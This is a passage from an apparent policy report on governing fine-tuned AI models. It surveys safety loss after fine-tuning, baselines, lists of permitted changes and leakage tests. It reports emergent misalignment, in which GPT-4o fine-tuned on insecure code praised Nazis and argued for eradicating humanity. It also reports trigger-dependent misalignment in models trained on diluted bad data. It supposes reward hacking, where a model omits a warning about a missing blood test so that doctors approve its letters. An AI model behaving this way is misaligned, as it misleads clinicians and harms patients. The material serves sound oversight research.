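SafeLoRA improved safety but reduced accuracy in one case, improved both in another, and worsened both in the third. A plan that only requires customers to use it would therefore guarantee very little.

Seth and colleagues report better figures for SafeGrad, which alters the training updates. Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.6 per cent of harmful requests after training on legal data with SafeGrad, compared with 51.9 per cent without it. The original model refused 80.3 per cent. A model that refuses more than it used to may also turn down legitimate requests, such as a doctor's question about a lethal dose, and the average does not measure this. Several other methods in the comparison barely beat ordinary fine-tuning.

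Repair after training is quick but needs care. One patch to the clinical assistant's weights took about four seconds and brought refusals back up from 57.5 to 72 per cent with no loss of medical accuracy. A different patch, applied at full strength, cut refusals to 13.5 per cent and medical accuracy to 20.7 per cent. A repaired model is a new version, so it needs the same tests as the fine-tune it replaces.

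### Emergent misalignment

The side effects so far mostly concern requests the model should have refused. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a narrow fine-tune can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on conversations in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and argued for eradicating humanity, none of which appeared in the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is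 the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

Two controls helped to isolate the cause. Models trained to answer the same requests with secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not the problem. In the other control, the assistant gave the same flawed code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course, and most of the misalignment disappeared.

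Since then, researchers have produced the effect with wrong advice in many fields. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers that were misaligned rose from zero to 40.7 per cent after the model was trained on risky financial advice. Ordinary customers' data may also contain wrong advice. A hospital archive, for example, probably contains some letters with wrong doses, though no one has shown that a few honest mistakes are enough to cause the effect.

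**How much depends on the model.** Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of bad answers before training and r′ is the rate afterwards. A model whose rate rises from 10 to 55 per cent has a Δ of 0.5. Average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Comparison models, which learned good answers to the same prompts, hardly changed.

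Ministral, at one extreme, also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, so part of its score may reflect a less competent model. In Qwen3.8-27B, at the other extreme, the adapter covered the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers, so full fine-tuning might have had a larger effect. Each combination had only one training run.

A fine-tuned model can score low on the usual questions and still have changed in other ways. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

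**Explanations.** On one account, the model infers from its training data what sort of character it is playing. An assistant that keeps handing over flawed code without a warning would be careless or malicious, so the model plays that character everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this account by identifying a pattern of internal activity that was already present in Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. The experiment covered only one model.

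*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away the internal structures that earlier safety training built. If the character account is right, the main danger is data that shows bad conduct, and the list should restrict content. If erosion is the cause, training on harmless data is dangerous too, and the list should restrict how far training may move the model. The controls with good answers support the character account for emergent misalignment, but the loss of refusals after harmless medical or legal training looks more like erosion, so the list probably needs both restrictions.

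**Attempts to reduce misalignment.** Adjusting the financial-advice model's internal activity towards honesty, without changing its weights, reduced misaligned answers from 40.7 per cent to between 21 and 24 per cent. Diluting the bad data can hide the problem while appearing to be much more effective. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent helpful conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer like code.

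The same pattern appeared with recipes. A model whose training set included poisonous fish dishes behaved well until a question mentioned fishing or the sea. Training GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples worked better, and left only 0.41 per cent of answers misaligned even with the code formatting.

The safety tests for the letters tool should therefore include harmful and innocent questions in the form the product uses, with the hospital's template and system prompt. General chat questions alone could miss a fault that appears only in that setting.

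### What predicts trouble

Besides bad advice in the data and a high learning rate, the breadth of the data seems to matter. Fine-tuning on general instructions eroded refusals far more than fine-tuning on maths did. Training on very restricted answer formats, such as a single letter, tends to damage the model's ability to answer anything else coherently.

The damage may also come from a small part of the dataset. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reviews evidence that an identifiable subset of harmless examples accounts for much of the loss of safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gives similarity between the customer's data and the developer's safety data as one possible reason, and notes that these harmless examples can pass filters designed to catch harmful text. Two hospitals could therefore supply equally harmless letters and get models that differ in safety.

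Early signs suggest that the base model can be used to anticipate misalignment after a fine-tune. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity in response to test questions, recorded before a narrow fine-tune, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This could help a reviewer decide which questions to test most heavily, but it does not yet give a limit that anyone could write into a plan.

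### Which effects can be bounded beforehand

In November 2026 Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, proposed a way to set a budget for side effects before training. The customer first collects reference prompts on which the model should keep behaving as it does now. The method then selects training examples that should improve the target task while hardly changing the answers to those prompts. Drift, D, is the average distance between the old and new models' probabilities for each possible answer (its Kullback–Leibler divergence). For any set of bad answers to the reference prompts,

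average increase in the probability of a bad answer ≤ √(D/2)

If D is 0.02, the probability of a bad answer can rise by at most 10 percentage points on average. Guaranteeing a rise of no more than 1 point requires keeping D below 0.0002.

The difficulty is that D is known only after training. Beforehand, the method estimates it as

D ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where Δθ is the planned change to the weights and F records how sensitive the answers to the reference prompts are to each weight. The estimate holds for small changes, and its error can grow with the cube of their size. The guarantee also applies to an idealised update, which real training only approximates.

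In their medical experiment, Jung and colleagues set the budget at 1. Even without the error term, the formula would then allow an increase of 71 points, which is no protection. They treat the budget as a setting to tune, and it is somewhat useful for that. The model lost 3.8 points on a truthfulness test, compared with 6.2 to 8.3 under other data selection methods, but its medical score rose by only 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9. Across different budgets, the ranking by predicted drift closely matched the ranking by measured drift.

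The experiment closest to customer service, a fine-tune for emotional-support conversations, required no such sacrifice. The model's scores in maths and general knowledge rose, but neither test would have shown whether it had become less likely to refuse requests.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows that a limit on the average also allows large changes on individual prompts. An average increase of 1 point could mean that the model has become slightly less reliable on every prompt, or that it now complies with one in a hundred requests it used to refuse.

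In a plan, the supplier can fix the base model, the type and amount of data, the learning rate and the number of passes, and can rank candidate datasets by how much they are likely to shift specified behaviours. But the supplier still has to measure each finished version, because the plan gives no way to predict its refusal rate to within a few points or to bound its behaviour outside the reference prompts, and two runs on the same data may differ.

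Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that explaining a shift in behaviour requires a reference version and a placebo, to separate the effect of an intervention from the general drift of training. If the version for the second hospital refuses fewer dangerous requests, the supplier could train another version on the first hospital's letters with the same settings. A similar drop in both would suggest that the settings caused it, and the supplier could lower the learning rate before rejecting the second hospital's data.

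## Choosing the baseline and listing the permitted fine-tunes

Two training runs on the same discharge letters can turn out differently, so a plan needs a fixed baseline to compare both against. A device maker starts with one, because the FDA has authorised a version of the device for a particular intended use. A general-purpose model usually has no authorised version and no particular intended use. Its developer can name a version as the baseline, but nobody has assessed that version for drafting discharge letters or for any other single use.

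### The missing baseline

CERRE traces the problem to the initial conformity assessment. This assessment fixes the purpose of a high-risk system, but a general-purpose system never goes through it. For example, a university might give its teachers a general assistant, which they use to write exam exercises and sample solutions before grading the students' answers by hand. Some uses of AI in education are high-risk, so the university needs to know whether it has changed the assistant's purpose. CERRE finds no straightforward answer, partly because there is no assessed purpose to compare with. If the provider then adds planning and tool use, the assistant may begin to contribute to high-risk tasks that nobody assigned to it.

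For fine-tuning, the missing purpose is a bigger problem than the missing version. A version number is easy to record, but a comparison also needs a standard for what counts as worse, which depends on the purpose. If the letters tool starts answering questions about lethal doses that the base model refused, that may be an improvement for hospital doctors but a serious fault in an app for the public.

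A usable baseline record would contain the exact model version, its purpose, the test results, and the system prompt and filters used in the tests. Without a record of the prompt and filters, the supplier could not tell whether a later drop in refusals came from its training or from a reworded prompt.

### The developer's own assessment

For most models, the only assessment is the developer's. Developers of leading models commonly publish safety results at release, and EU law requires evaluations of models with systemic risk. These results cover the same model that customers will fine-tune, and they come from the people with the most access to it. They are free to customers, and a scheme could start using them without waiting for new legislation.

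The drawback is that the developer picked the tests and decided which results were good enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) studied whether FDA-style oversight would suit AI models, drawing on 20 interviews and a literature review. It concluded that, across industries, third-party evaluations have consistently been of higher quality than those done by companies or their business partners.

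The letters supplier may also be unable to check whether its own version still meets the baseline. If the developer reports that its model refuses 96 per cent of harmful requests but keeps the test questions secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass, the supplier cannot run the test itself. The developer then has to either rerun the test on each fine-tune or share the questions with someone who will.

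### Approval of the model by a regulator

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme much closer to a device authorisation, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above a large compute threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and on experiments to show that the model meets each one. The regulator would check the results, repeat a sample of the experiments, and then issue a "model deployment card" stating the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model. Any other deployment would be illegal.

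This would solve most of the baseline problem. The certification basis would supply tests and limits that an outsider had agreed to, and the deployment card would serve as the statement of intended use. A scheme for fine-tunes could also immediately adopt the proposal's idea that, if customers will be able to fine-tune a model, the tests before release should consider what fine-tuning can bring out of it. A baseline built on such tests would show how the model behaves at release and how far a plausible fine-tune can change that behavior.

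But no regulator appears to run such a regime, and building one would be hard. *Certified Safe* classes several obstacles as "deep", meaning they need significant further work. Two are writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets each one. A compute threshold would also leave out the smaller models that many suppliers fine-tune.

The proposal's rules on fine-tuning suit a developer that makes a few updates a year better than a service with thousands of customers fine-tuning its model. A developer that fine-tunes the model during the assessment would have to repeat a large sample of the tests already done. After release, it would notify the regulator before fine-tuning the model to fix a safety problem, and rerun some of the tests if the change is significant, while the model stays in use. *Certified Safe* points out that automated tests may cost little to repeat,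 but a regulator would still have to decide how to handle customers' fine-tunes.

### Assessment of each finished application

Assessing the finished application avoids having to decide what a general-purpose model is for. The supplier would have its letters tool assessed in the way the first hospital uses it, with a doctor checking each letter, and that version and purpose would become the baseline. As the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, some risks, such as different effects on different groups of people, may be identifiable only once the intended use is clear. A health regulator is also better placed than an AI regulator to judge which errors in a drug list are tolerable.

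Such an assessment is weak because it covers so little. Tests on letters leave out nearly everything else the underlying model can do, and they can miss effects on neighbouring software. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward after surgery. The maker of the risk estimator retrains it on more recent patients, under a change plan declared in advance, which improves the estimator's accuracy for elderly patients. The alarm system may now perform worse, although it hasn't changed, because its maker validated it on the old risk scores.

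The letters tool could cause the same problem if a family doctor's software reads the drug list from each letter. A fine-tune that moved the list to match a new template might pass every test of writing quality and still prevent the software from importing the list. The baseline for an application should therefore name the systems that use the model's output.

### Combining the substitutes

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends one approval for the model and a second, from the sector's existing regulator, for high-risk uses. According to the institute, the FDA does something similar with device components. Once it has reviewed a component, it can review it faster the next time a maker uses it.

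Until a regulator approves models, the most workable baseline combines the developer's assessment of the exact base model with the supplier's assessment of its own tool. The supplier, or the developer on its behalf, would then compare the second hospital's version with the base model on refusals and other general behaviour, and compare its letters with those of the version already in use at the first hospital.

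The baseline and the list of permitted fine-tunes work together only while they refer to the same model. The FDA treats an authorised plan as a technological characteristic of the device it came with, so a maker cannot use the plan for a different device. A plan for fine-tunes should likewise lapse when the developer retires the base model.

### What an entry on the list should describe

Once the baseline is fixed, the drafter has to say which fine-tunes of it the plan permits. The word "fine-tuning" is too vague for this. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, point out that it can mean updating every weight, updating only some layers or training an adapter. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) defines it as training the last layer of a network, which would exclude full fine-tuning and most LoRA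 adapters. If a plan used that definition, a customer could do a great deal of training that the plan didn't cover.

Afdideh and colleagues describe 48 ways of changing a trained model by six properties: what changes, why, what data it needs, how long it lasts, how much of the model it affects, and what type of model it applies to. In their scheme, LoRA updates parameters to specialise a model or save computing power. The change needs a small labelled dataset, lasts until someone replaces it, and affects part of the model or a detachable module.

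The scheme provides good terms for writing a plan, but it does not rate how dangerous a change is. Afdideh and colleagues say that whether a change needs a new assessment depends on its purpose, risk and setting. They exclude output filters and human review because these do not alter the model itself, but a list of permitted fine-tunes has to cover both. The seven properties below vary considerably in usefulness.

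| Property | How someone can check it | How well it tracks risk |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The customer's declaration, compared with the training data and later use | Well, if the declaration is true |
| User group | Contracts and login controls | Well, where harm depends on who reads the answer |
| Data source and type | Records of origin, automated scans, reading a sample | Fairly well for openly bad content, poorly for data that looks harmless |
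| Training method | The job record | Weakly, except where the customer writes its own grader |
| Amount of training | The job record, which shows examples, passes and learning rate | Weakly |
| Parts of the model altered | The job record, or a comparison of the weights | Poorly |
| Safeguards kept in place | Settings, for filters and human review; tests, for refusals | Well |

The properties that are easiest to check are the least useful for judging risk. A fine-tuning service can read the number of training passes from its own records, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers rose and then fell during training, so a cap of two passes could stop training when they are most frequent. Adapter size is no better a guide. Afdideh and colleagues add two techniques that can alter behaviour substantially with almost no compute: knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts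 stored in a model, and activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs.

The entry should still include training settings, because a cap on the learning rate is sensible and fixed settings make versions comparable, but these settings alone are not enough to justify approval.

Purpose and user group are much more informative, but the developer depends on the customer to state them honestly. It can at least check whether the training data contradicts what the customer stated. If a customer declares that it is training a model to draft discharge letters and uploads 5,000 conversations about investments, a reviewer who reads twenty of them will notice. A customer that trains on real letters and then offers the model to patients is harder to catch, because the training data contains no sign of this.

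An entry can require that the training data be the customer's own documents from a stated period, and that a named person has checked a sample for mistakes. These requirements would remove some of the wrong doses from a hospital archive. They would not reveal which harmless letters weaken the model's refusals when it is trained on them, so the data rule has to be backed by tests.

For reinforcement learning, the entry should also fix which grader is used, because there are no example answers for a reviewer to read before training starts. If the supplier rewards the model whenever a doctor accepts a letter without editing it, the model might learn to leave out the sentence saying that a blood test is still missing, because doctors tend to stop and edit when they see that sentence.

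A promise to "keep all safety features" mixes up two kinds of safeguard. Filters, system prompts and human review are outside the model, so anyone with access to the settings can confirm that they are still there. The model's refusals depend on its weights, which the fine-tune changes, so the customer can promise only to measure them afterwards, not to keep them.

An entry should name the base model and specify how the change lasts, an item on Afdideh and colleagues' list that a drafter might forget. Side effects may build up if the supplier trains each new version on top of the previous one, whereas starting every round of training from the base model discards any side effects along with the old adapter.

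An entry for the letters tool might then read: "Each fine-tune starts afresh from the named base model and uses supervised LoRA training on 2,000 to 10,000 of one hospital's own discharge letters and the matching notes. Its purpose is to make the model follow that hospital's template and abbreviations. A doctor checks each letter before it is sent, and the developer's filters stay unchanged." An entry that said only "periodic retraining on hospital data" would allow this fine-tune, but it would also allow one that turned the model into a chatbot for patients.

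### Sorting changes into three groups

A list also needs a procedure for each kind of change. Some changes can go ahead at once, because they restore something already accepted or because software outside the model limits what can go wrong. Others can go ahead if the new version passes tests fixed in advance. The rest need individual review, because they change the purpose, the users or the safeguards so much that the existing tests no longer measure the danger.

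CERRE's typology helps to make sure that the list is complete. It divides the changes that can affect the risk of a high-risk system into four layers: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the organisation that uses and supervises it. Applied to the letters tool, it might give this:

| Layer | Permitted | Permitted after testing | Referred for individual review |
|---|---|---|---|
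| Model | Going back to an earlier accepted adapter | Retraining on a new hospital's letters | Training the model to suggest diagnoses |
| System | Correcting the hospital's address in the template | Rewriting the system prompt, or adding a tool that looks up drug names | Letting the tool order drugs |
| Safeguards | Restoring the developer's default filters | Loosening a filter that blocks ordinary dosage instructions | Switching off the filter for self-harm |
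| Organisation | Adding another trained doctor to check letters | Having pharmacists check the drug lists | Sending letters that nobody has checked |

The "permitted" column contains no new training. That is probably right for any model that writes free text, because fine-tuning on harmless data has often weakened refusals. An exception might be an adapter that sorts incoming letters into twelve hospital departments, where ordinary software rejects any output other than the twelve names. The hospital would still want to know how often the adapter picks the wrong department, but a loss of refusals could hardly affect anyone.

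The list covers the other layers because a supplier can often get the same result by changing any of several layers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes organisations that adapt a high-risk system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it so they can argue they have not substantially modified it, even where the effect is the same. If the list covered only training, the letters supplier could make its tool suggest diagnoses by rewriting the system prompt. A new purpose should go to individual review whichever layer the supplier changes.

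Anything missing from the list should also go to individual review. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers and deployers document the modifications they plan or can foresee. It also recommends that a substantial modification outside that scope trigger further checks, such as an outside audit or red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The institute warns that companies have an incentive to report too little, and cites cases in aviation where they underreported changes to avoid costs such as retraining. A fine-tuning customer that can choose between "after testing" and "individual review" will want the quicker route. The developer should make that choice instead, since it gains only the fee from mislabeling one customer's job, or the rules should be simple enough for software to apply.

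CERRE also wants the EU's AI Office to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, written for engineers as much as for lawyers. These lists would give drafters a common starting point, and worked examples of both kinds of change would probably help more than a longer definition.

### Narrow entries, broad entries and classes

The FDA's preference for a few specific changes extends to devices of all kinds, according to draft guidance quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). A reviewer who approves a change without seeing the result has to be sure that the test fits the change. A maker with one device and three planned updates can accept the FDA's rule.

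A fine-tuning service cannot get specific fine-tunes approved in advance if "specific" means one customer's project. Suppose 2,000 customers each fine-tune four times a year. Reviewing the resulting 8,000 versions at one working day each would take about 36 full-time reviewers. The service also could not list the projects beforehand, because most customers have not thought of them yet.

Entries can also be too broad. "Fine-tuning for professional writing" would cover discharge letters, legal contracts and press releases, and no single quality test suits all three. CERRE observes that the provider of a high-risk system already faces this choice when it decides how broadly to define its first assessment. With a broad definition, the provider does most of the testing at the outset, while a narrow one leaves customers to seek reassessment later. A developer that sells fine-tuning has a commercial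 reason to prefer broad entries, and should have to run more tests to get them.

The solution is to approve fine-tunes as a class. Its members would share a base model, a training method and a kind of purpose, such as drafting documents that a qualified professional checks before use. The developer would set limits for general behaviour, such as refusals, that every version in the class must meet, and each customer would add limits for its own task. A class is too broad if the general tests don't make sense for some of its members, as would happen if it included both a tool for toxicologists and a homework helper for children.

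Approving a class of fine-tunes means approving a recipe before anyone has used it on most of the data it will be applied to. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* finds support for this in EU law. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the accuracy that users can expect, but does not prescribe how to measure it. The paper argues that if the provider retrains the system, this figure should describe the recipe, because results from one version do not describe the next. The paper links this figure to a claim about the failure rate of future versions, which neither the Act nor the FDA explicitly calls for.

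A developer could estimate such a rate by training sample versions on data from different customers before it opens the class. If all n of them pass, the highest true failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

p is about 9.5 per cent with 30 samples and about 1 per cent with 300. These figures also assume that future customers' data will resemble the samples, and customers' data is often unusual. Even at 1 per cent, a service with 8,000 new versions a year would expect up to 80 bad ones. So approving a class can replace reviewing each project, but each version still has to pass its own tests.

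### Freezing the weights instead

A regulator or developer who finds all this too much trouble could forbid training altogether and let customers change only the software around a fixed model, within a list of permitted edits. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* argues for this approach in credit decisions, and its simulation is the fullest test so far of a fixed list combined with an automatic gate.

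The simulated lender screens customers for suspicious owners. Its software flags a case if a name matches certain lists or news reports and the person owns at least 25 per cent of the company. A supervisor then reinterprets the rule. In some runs the ownership threshold rises, in others certain kinds of match no longer count, and in the rest the software must calculate a person's effective stake through a chain of companies. Each change means the old software flags too many people, and a search program proposes edits to correct it.

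To show what the gate contributed beyond its 144 harmless edits, the paper replaced it with a simpler check that accepted any edit that reduced visible errors in recent cases. With this check, the software adopted 550 edits, 309 of which made it worse. In 49 of 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10 per cent of the cases it should have flagged.

The simpler check failed because the lender's analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5 per cent of the cleared ones, so software that stopped flagging people appeared to improve. In the runs where a moderate number of match types dropped out of the rule, the software missed an average of 79.7 per cent of the cases it should have flagged without the gate, compared with 1.8 per cent with it. One rejected edit, which would have ignored matches with formal designations, cut false alarms by 6.2 percentage points but would also have reversed 12.9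 per cent of the software's correct decisions.

The gate also rejected correct edits. When the test cases were still labelled under the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposed edits, including the exactly correct one 470 times. The letters supplier would have the same problem in the spring, when the first hospital changes its template. If the supplier scores new versions against old letters, the versions that follow the new template will fail. In the most severe runs with ownership chains, the gate blocked the right correction half the time, because its limit on newly wrong answers was too tight for such a large change.

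These results support combining a list of permitted changes with a test, but they provide little evidence on whether frozen weights are safer than fine-tuning, because no arm of the experiment changed any weights. Neither the simulated agent nor the search program was a language model, the data were synthetic, and the set of possible edits was designed to contain the right answer. A language model that writes its own prompts could propose edits outside any such set.

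Freezing the model also prevents the system from learning anything that instructions and tools cannot express, a limitation the paper accepts. For the letters tool that may not matter much. The supplier could put the hospital's template and abbreviations in the system prompt, add a few sample letters, and compare the result with a fine-tuned version before deciding whether training is worth the extra testing. A drafter could reasonably require that comparison before allowing a fine-tune. But if the base model cannot do a customer's task from instructions, the customer would have to fine-tune or give up. The paper's gate also does not guard against changes that a hosting company makes to the model, so even a plan that forbids fine-tuning needs a fixed model version and a set of standard prompts to run regularly.

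## Testing each fine-tune against limits set beforehand

The letters supplier may retrain on a new hospital's letters only if the new version passes its tests. The tests must check whether the fine-tune improved what it was supposed to improve, whether the required safety behaviour survived, and whether anything else changed.

Answering the first question requires comparing outputs with correct answers. Staff at the second hospital could mark 300 letters from the old version and 300 from the new one, and the plan could require that significantly more of the new letters follow the template. For the second question, the supplier only has to show that nothing important got worse, so the plan sets a margin, as an FDA plan does for a device's sensitivity.

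Ciaperoni and colleagues give an invented example of a medical model that should tell people with urgent symptoms to call for help. It does so 85 per cent of the time at first, 90 per cent after medical fine-tuning, and 20 per cent after someone adds a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. With a threshold of 10 points fixed beforehand, the fine-tune passes and the prompt fails. A supplier that tested only medical knowledge might miss the fall.

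Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, combine the two questions in one rule for software that sorts cases into two groups. An update is acceptable if no measure gets worse by more than its margin and at least one gets better. In one of their examples, a stroke detector has 87 per cent sensitivity and 89 per cent specificity. With margins of 5 points, an update could change these to 84 and 92 per cent, but not to 80 and 95.

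The third question is harder because nobody can write down the correct answers to everything else a model might be asked. But a tester can still check whether two models disagree without knowing the correct answers.

### Declaring the scope before training

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, built a test for the third question on this idea. They call it a "declared change envelope", and it works in five steps:

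1. Before training, the developer declares the scope, meaning the inputs on which the update should change behaviour. The declaration can be a rule, a written description that a fixed AI model applies to each input, or a score with a cut-off. The developer then publishes a hash, a short code computed from the declaration. Any later edit would produce a different code, so nobody can redraw the scope around the results.
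2. The developer trains the new version.
3. The old and new models both process the same traffic.
4. An auditor counts how often the two models decide differently on inputs outside the scope.
5. A statistical test shows whether that count is low enough to certify a limit, such as 5 per cent.

The quantity under test is the leakage:

λ = P(d₀(x) ≠ d₁(x) | x ∉ E)

Here E is the declared scope, x is an input, and d₀ and d₁ are the decisions of the old and new models. Leakage is the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the new model decides differently from the old one.

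For example, a hospital using the adapter that sorts incoming letters into twelve departments might want letters about joint pain, a tenth of its post, to go to rheumatology instead of orthopaedics. In a test on 10,000 letters, the new version sorts 600 of the 1,000 joint-pain letters differently from the old one, along with 180 of the other 9,000. Leakage is 180 out of 9,000, or 2 per cent, and total change is 780 out of 10,000, or 7.8 per cent.

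A limit of 5 per cent on total change would reject this update, although the hospital asked for most of the changes. The reason is clear from the formula

total change = m·λ_in + (1 − m)·λ

where m is the share of traffic inside the scope and λ_in is the share of decisions that changed there. The first term is what the customer wanted. In one of Usama and Qadir's medical fine-tunes, medical questions made up 18.4 per cent of the traffic and 22.1 per cent of the answers to them changed. That alone comes to 4.1 per cent, so a 2 per cent limit on total change would have rejected the fine-tune even if it had leaked nothing. Raising the limit to 5 per cent would let it through, but would also admit a version that changed no medical answers and 6 per cent of all the others.

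A limit on total change does suit updates that should change nothing, such as compressing a model so that it runs more cheaply. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) points out that if two models give the same answer, neither can be more accurate on that input. The loss of accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of inputs on which they disagree. In the paper's experiments, 56 per cent of harmless updates passed on this basis without any human labels. For updates that needed labels, people judged a sample of the disagreements, which took a median of 327 labels compared with 2,906 for labelling traffic at random. But the method tests only whether a model got worse overall, so it can't show where the changes happened. It also doesn't cover open-ended text that a judge has to score.

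A developer could try to pass the leakage test by declaring a very wide scope, because leakage is zero by definition if the scope is all traffic. A certificate should therefore state m next to the limit, and a reviewer should ask why a fine-tune for joint-pain letters needs a scope that covers half the post.

### How far ordinary fine-tunes leak

Usama and Qadir tried the method on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained LoRA adapters on 2,000 medical exam questions, on 2,000 legal questions, and on a made-up company policy of filing science and technology news under business. Only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions were inside the declared scope.

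The medical fine-tune of Qwen changed 9.9 per cent of the answers outside medicine, whereas rerunning the old model with its requests grouped differently changed 0.7 per cent. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points even though 7.7 per cent of the non-medical answers had switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The policy fine-tune leaked even more, 21.8 per cent on Qwen and 30.5 per cent on Llama, because the models had partly learned to prefer the letter C. In the training questions, science was always option D and business was always option C. More than 80 per cent of the stray changes were switches to C, in questions unrelated to news. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, leakage fell to 7.9 and 11.4 per cent. Similarly, if nearly all of a hospital's sample letters came from the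 cardiology ward, the model might learn to arrange a heart check for everyone.

Usama and Qadir then tried anchoring, which adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the new model drifts from the old one's decisions:

training loss = task loss + β × average KL(old ‖ new)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of drift that *SAFE-DRIFT* uses for its budget, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average runs over ordinary prompts from outside the scope, and nobody has to label them. This table gives leakage with β set to 1:

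| Fine-tune | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, anchored | Llama, ordinary | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

None of the ordinary LoRA fine-tunes passed at a limit of 5 per cent. With anchoring, all six combinations had a version that passed, after between 200 and 1,750 inputs from outside the scope. Llama's medical fine-tune needed a β of 10, which reduced leakage to 2.5 per cent. The results held when the researchers retrained the models with new random seeds and tested them on held-out questions.

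Simpler remedies did worse than anchoring. The policy fine-tune of Qwen leaked at least 12.1 per cent under all nine combinations of learning rate and training length. Shrinking the finished adapter to a quarter of its strength cut leakage to 4.4 per cent but also removed more than half of the intended change. Anchoring kept the policy change intact, though it reduced Qwen's small gain in medicine from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

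Anchoring prompts must have the same format as the traffic they are meant to protect. Anchoring on general chat text barely helped the multiple-choice models. Mistral-7B leaked too much to pass reliably under any setting. A customer that can only upload data and choose a few settings cannot add a penalty to the training objective, so the fine-tuning service would have to build it in.

Drift also works as a cheap first check. Across 256 trained versions, leakage closely tracked average drift on inputs outside the scope. The researchers used data the developer has before the audit to calculate a rough ceiling on each version's leakage. Of the 99 versions with a ceiling below 10 per cent, 93 leaked less than 5 per cent. A supplier could use this check to discard bad candidates before paying for a full test.

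### What a leakage limit can miss

A leakage certificate gives an average, which can hide large changes on a small group of inputs. When Usama and Qadir taught Qwen 400 false facts with anchoring, the overall leakage was only 5.3 per cent. But on closely related questions about other subjects, which made up less than 4 per cent of the traffic, the new model changed 89 per cent of its answers. A plan for a hospital should therefore set separate limits for groups that matter, such as letters about children or about blood thinners.

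Refusals need their own limit as well. On 720 unsafe prompts, one medical fine-tune of Qwen lowered the refusal rate by just 0.4 points, from 95.7 to 95.3 per cent. It had started to comply with about nine prompts that the old model refused, and to refuse about six that the old model had answered. A reviewer should read those nine answers, because the small net change says nothing about how dangerous they are. (About 1 per cent of refusal decisions also changed when the old model simply ran again. And these models had trained only on answer letters, so the small effect is a poor guide to fine-tuning on whole conversations.)

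Leakage adds up over a series of updates. After four ordinary updates in a row, 19 per cent of Qwen's decisions outside all four scopes had changed, compared with 4.3 per cent after four anchored ones. The guaranteed limit for a series is the sum of the limits for each update, so twenty updates at 5 per cent each have a combined limit of 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. A supplier that retrains every month would reach twenty updates in less than two years, which is another reason to compare every version with the original.

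The biggest gap is open-ended text. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 opening messages from chat conversations and had another AI model judge whether the substance of each response had changed. Changing only the number of messages processed at once altered the substance of 21.4 per cent of the unchanged Qwen's responses and 11.4 per cent of the unchanged Llama's. This batch size slightly affects the rounding in a model's arithmetic, which can change a word, and in a long answer one different word can change everything after it. Ordinary fine-tunes changed 40 to 51 per cent of responses and anchored ones 23 to 40 per cent. No version passed, even at a limit of 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, no version could have passed, because even the old model would have exceeded the limit when compared with itself.

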